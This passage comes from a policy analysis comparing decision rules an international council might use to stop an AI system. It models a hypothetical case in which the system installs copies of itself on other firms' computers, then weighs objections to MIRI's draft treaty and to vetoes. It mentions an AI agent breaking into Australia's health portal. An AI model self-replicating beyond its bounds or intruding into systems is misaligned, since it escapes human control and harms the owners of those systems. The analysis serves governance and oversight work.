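To compare the rules that such bodies might use, suppose the thirty port states have put a five-member council in charge of their system, with one seat held by the host state. At hour 0, an operator reports that the system is installing copies of itself on other firms' computers. By hour 36, there will be too many copies to find. The host state says the alarm is false and opposes stopping the system.

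The results depend on these assumptions:

- The danger is real. The other four council members judge honestly, recognise a real emergency nine times out of ten, and take 24 hours each on average, as in the earlier model.
- An official is on duty. She is as accurate as a government but decides in four hours on average.
- The host state keeps the original system running whatever the council decides.
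- The copies spread through the other twenty-nine countries' ports. Those countries can contain them by disconnecting from the system, which takes eight hours, so an order has to come by hour 28.
- Under the blocking vote, the official proposes a stop, which takes effect after 12 hours unless four of the five members reject it.

| Rule | Usual hour of decision | Chance of an order by hour 28 | Likely compliance | Weakest point |
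|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous council | never | 0% | no order to obey, though some ports may disconnect on their own | the host state's veto |
| Provisional order by an official | hour 4 | 90% | good, except among the host state's friends | a single person's judgement |
| 12-hour blocking vote | hour 16 | 88% | best, because governments had a chance to object | twelve more hours of copying |
| Stop by any member | hour 6 | 98% | worst, especially if a rival of the host state gave the order | false alarms and abuse |

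The hours and percentages follow from the assumptions. The compliance column is a guess based on how states behaved in the precedents outside AI.

None of the four rules stops the original system. An order only gives the other twenty-nine countries a lawful reason to disconnect, all on the same day. If the copies could spread without passing through those countries, the council would fail under every rule.

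The blocking vote takes up a third of the available time, yet if the alarm were false, the members would cancel the stop only about 15% of the time, even with the host state already voting against the stop. It would make more sense for the official's order to take effect at once, so that the copying does not continue during the 12 hours governments have to cancel it.

Letting any member order a stop gives the best chance of acting in time, but it would also turn 19% of false alarms into stops, compared with 5% for the official. Letting any member act loses its advantage if there is less time. If the harm became irreversible at hour 12, an order would have to come by hour 4. The official would meet that deadline in 57% of cases and the four willing members in 45%, and the blocking vote would always be too late.

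The real texts would handle this case poorly. If the host state were the United States or China, MIRI's Executive Council would be in the same position as the unanimous council, and its pause power doesn't cover a system already in use. If the fifteen-member agency's powers extended to deployed systems, it would vote at hour 24, with four hours to spare. The European Commission could try an interim order within a day if it could show an apparent breach of the AI Act, but the order would protect only European ports.

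### Objections to the drafts

#### Global control as such

The US government objects to any international authority over AI, however well designed. IPS Journal quotes Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as telling the Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." The Commission's experience partly supports him. It has specialist staff and legal powers over the companies, yet three months after those powers took effect it was still asking how many incidents there had been. A new agency with less money, answering to thirty governments, would probably know less.

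The critics can also point out that a national government ordered the quickest official stop so far without needing a treaty. The worked case supports them too, since no council could reach a system that its host state was determined to keep running. The drafts would also require a lot of surveillance. MIRI's team acknowledges that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, but argues that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

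This is a strong case against giving an international body sole control of the shutdown switch, but a weaker one against having such a body at all. The companies do not know what their own agents do, which is a reason to let outsiders inspect the logs, and a purely national system leaves other countries without recourse when the host state will not act. The US position has not ruled out all cooperation either, since Washington proposed the channel with China.

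The politics may also be shifting. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement after voters' concerns about AI helped Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November 2026. But Trump remains president, and a treaty would need his signature.

#### A council of two

Other critics worry more about who would exercise global control than about the control itself. MIRI's Council would let two governments decide which models the rest of the world may train. Other states could take part in discussions if the two invited them, and could join the Council if they had enough bargaining power. The IPS Journal article makes a similar complaint about the Security Council's meeting on AI, where nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke except government representatives. Under MIRI's plan, the two powers would supervise Australia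 like any other country, even though an American agent broke into its health portal.

MIRI's team defends the small Council as realistic, since these two countries lead in AI and no agreement would work without them. It also argues that an agreement is most responsive when few parties have to approve a change. That is true if every council member must agree, but a larger council that decides by majority can be faster than two members who each have a veto. In the earlier model, two governments take 36 hours on average to agree, while three out of five take less than 19. Within 28 hours, the two would agree to stop 38% of real emergencies, compared with 72% for the majority of five. Excluding other countries would therefore reduce legitimacy without making decisions faster.

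The argument from realism is harder to answer, because the United States and China might accept a council of two with vetoes but would almost certainly refuse one where six other governments could overrule them. Other countries might prefer a working agreement between the two powers to a fairer one that neither joins. A compromise would be to give states without a seat on the Council rights such as receiving every alert, seeing the evidence, and disconnecting from a suspect system without penalty.

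#### Any veto at all

Some critics think that any veto defeats the purpose, because the state most likely to use it is the one whose company has caused the danger. The worked case supports this objection for vetoes over stops. A veto over the start of a training run, however, prevents the run. MIRI's draft contains both kinds, and only the veto over pauses lets a dangerous run continue.

Members could change the agreement, without rewriting all of it, so that pause orders take effect for a few days with no veto. After that, a member could end a pause only by persuading another state or passing a technical test. The United States and China might still refuse, since each would have to let an international official halt a national project. But each would lose a few days of computing, and in return would be assured that the official could also halt the other's projects.
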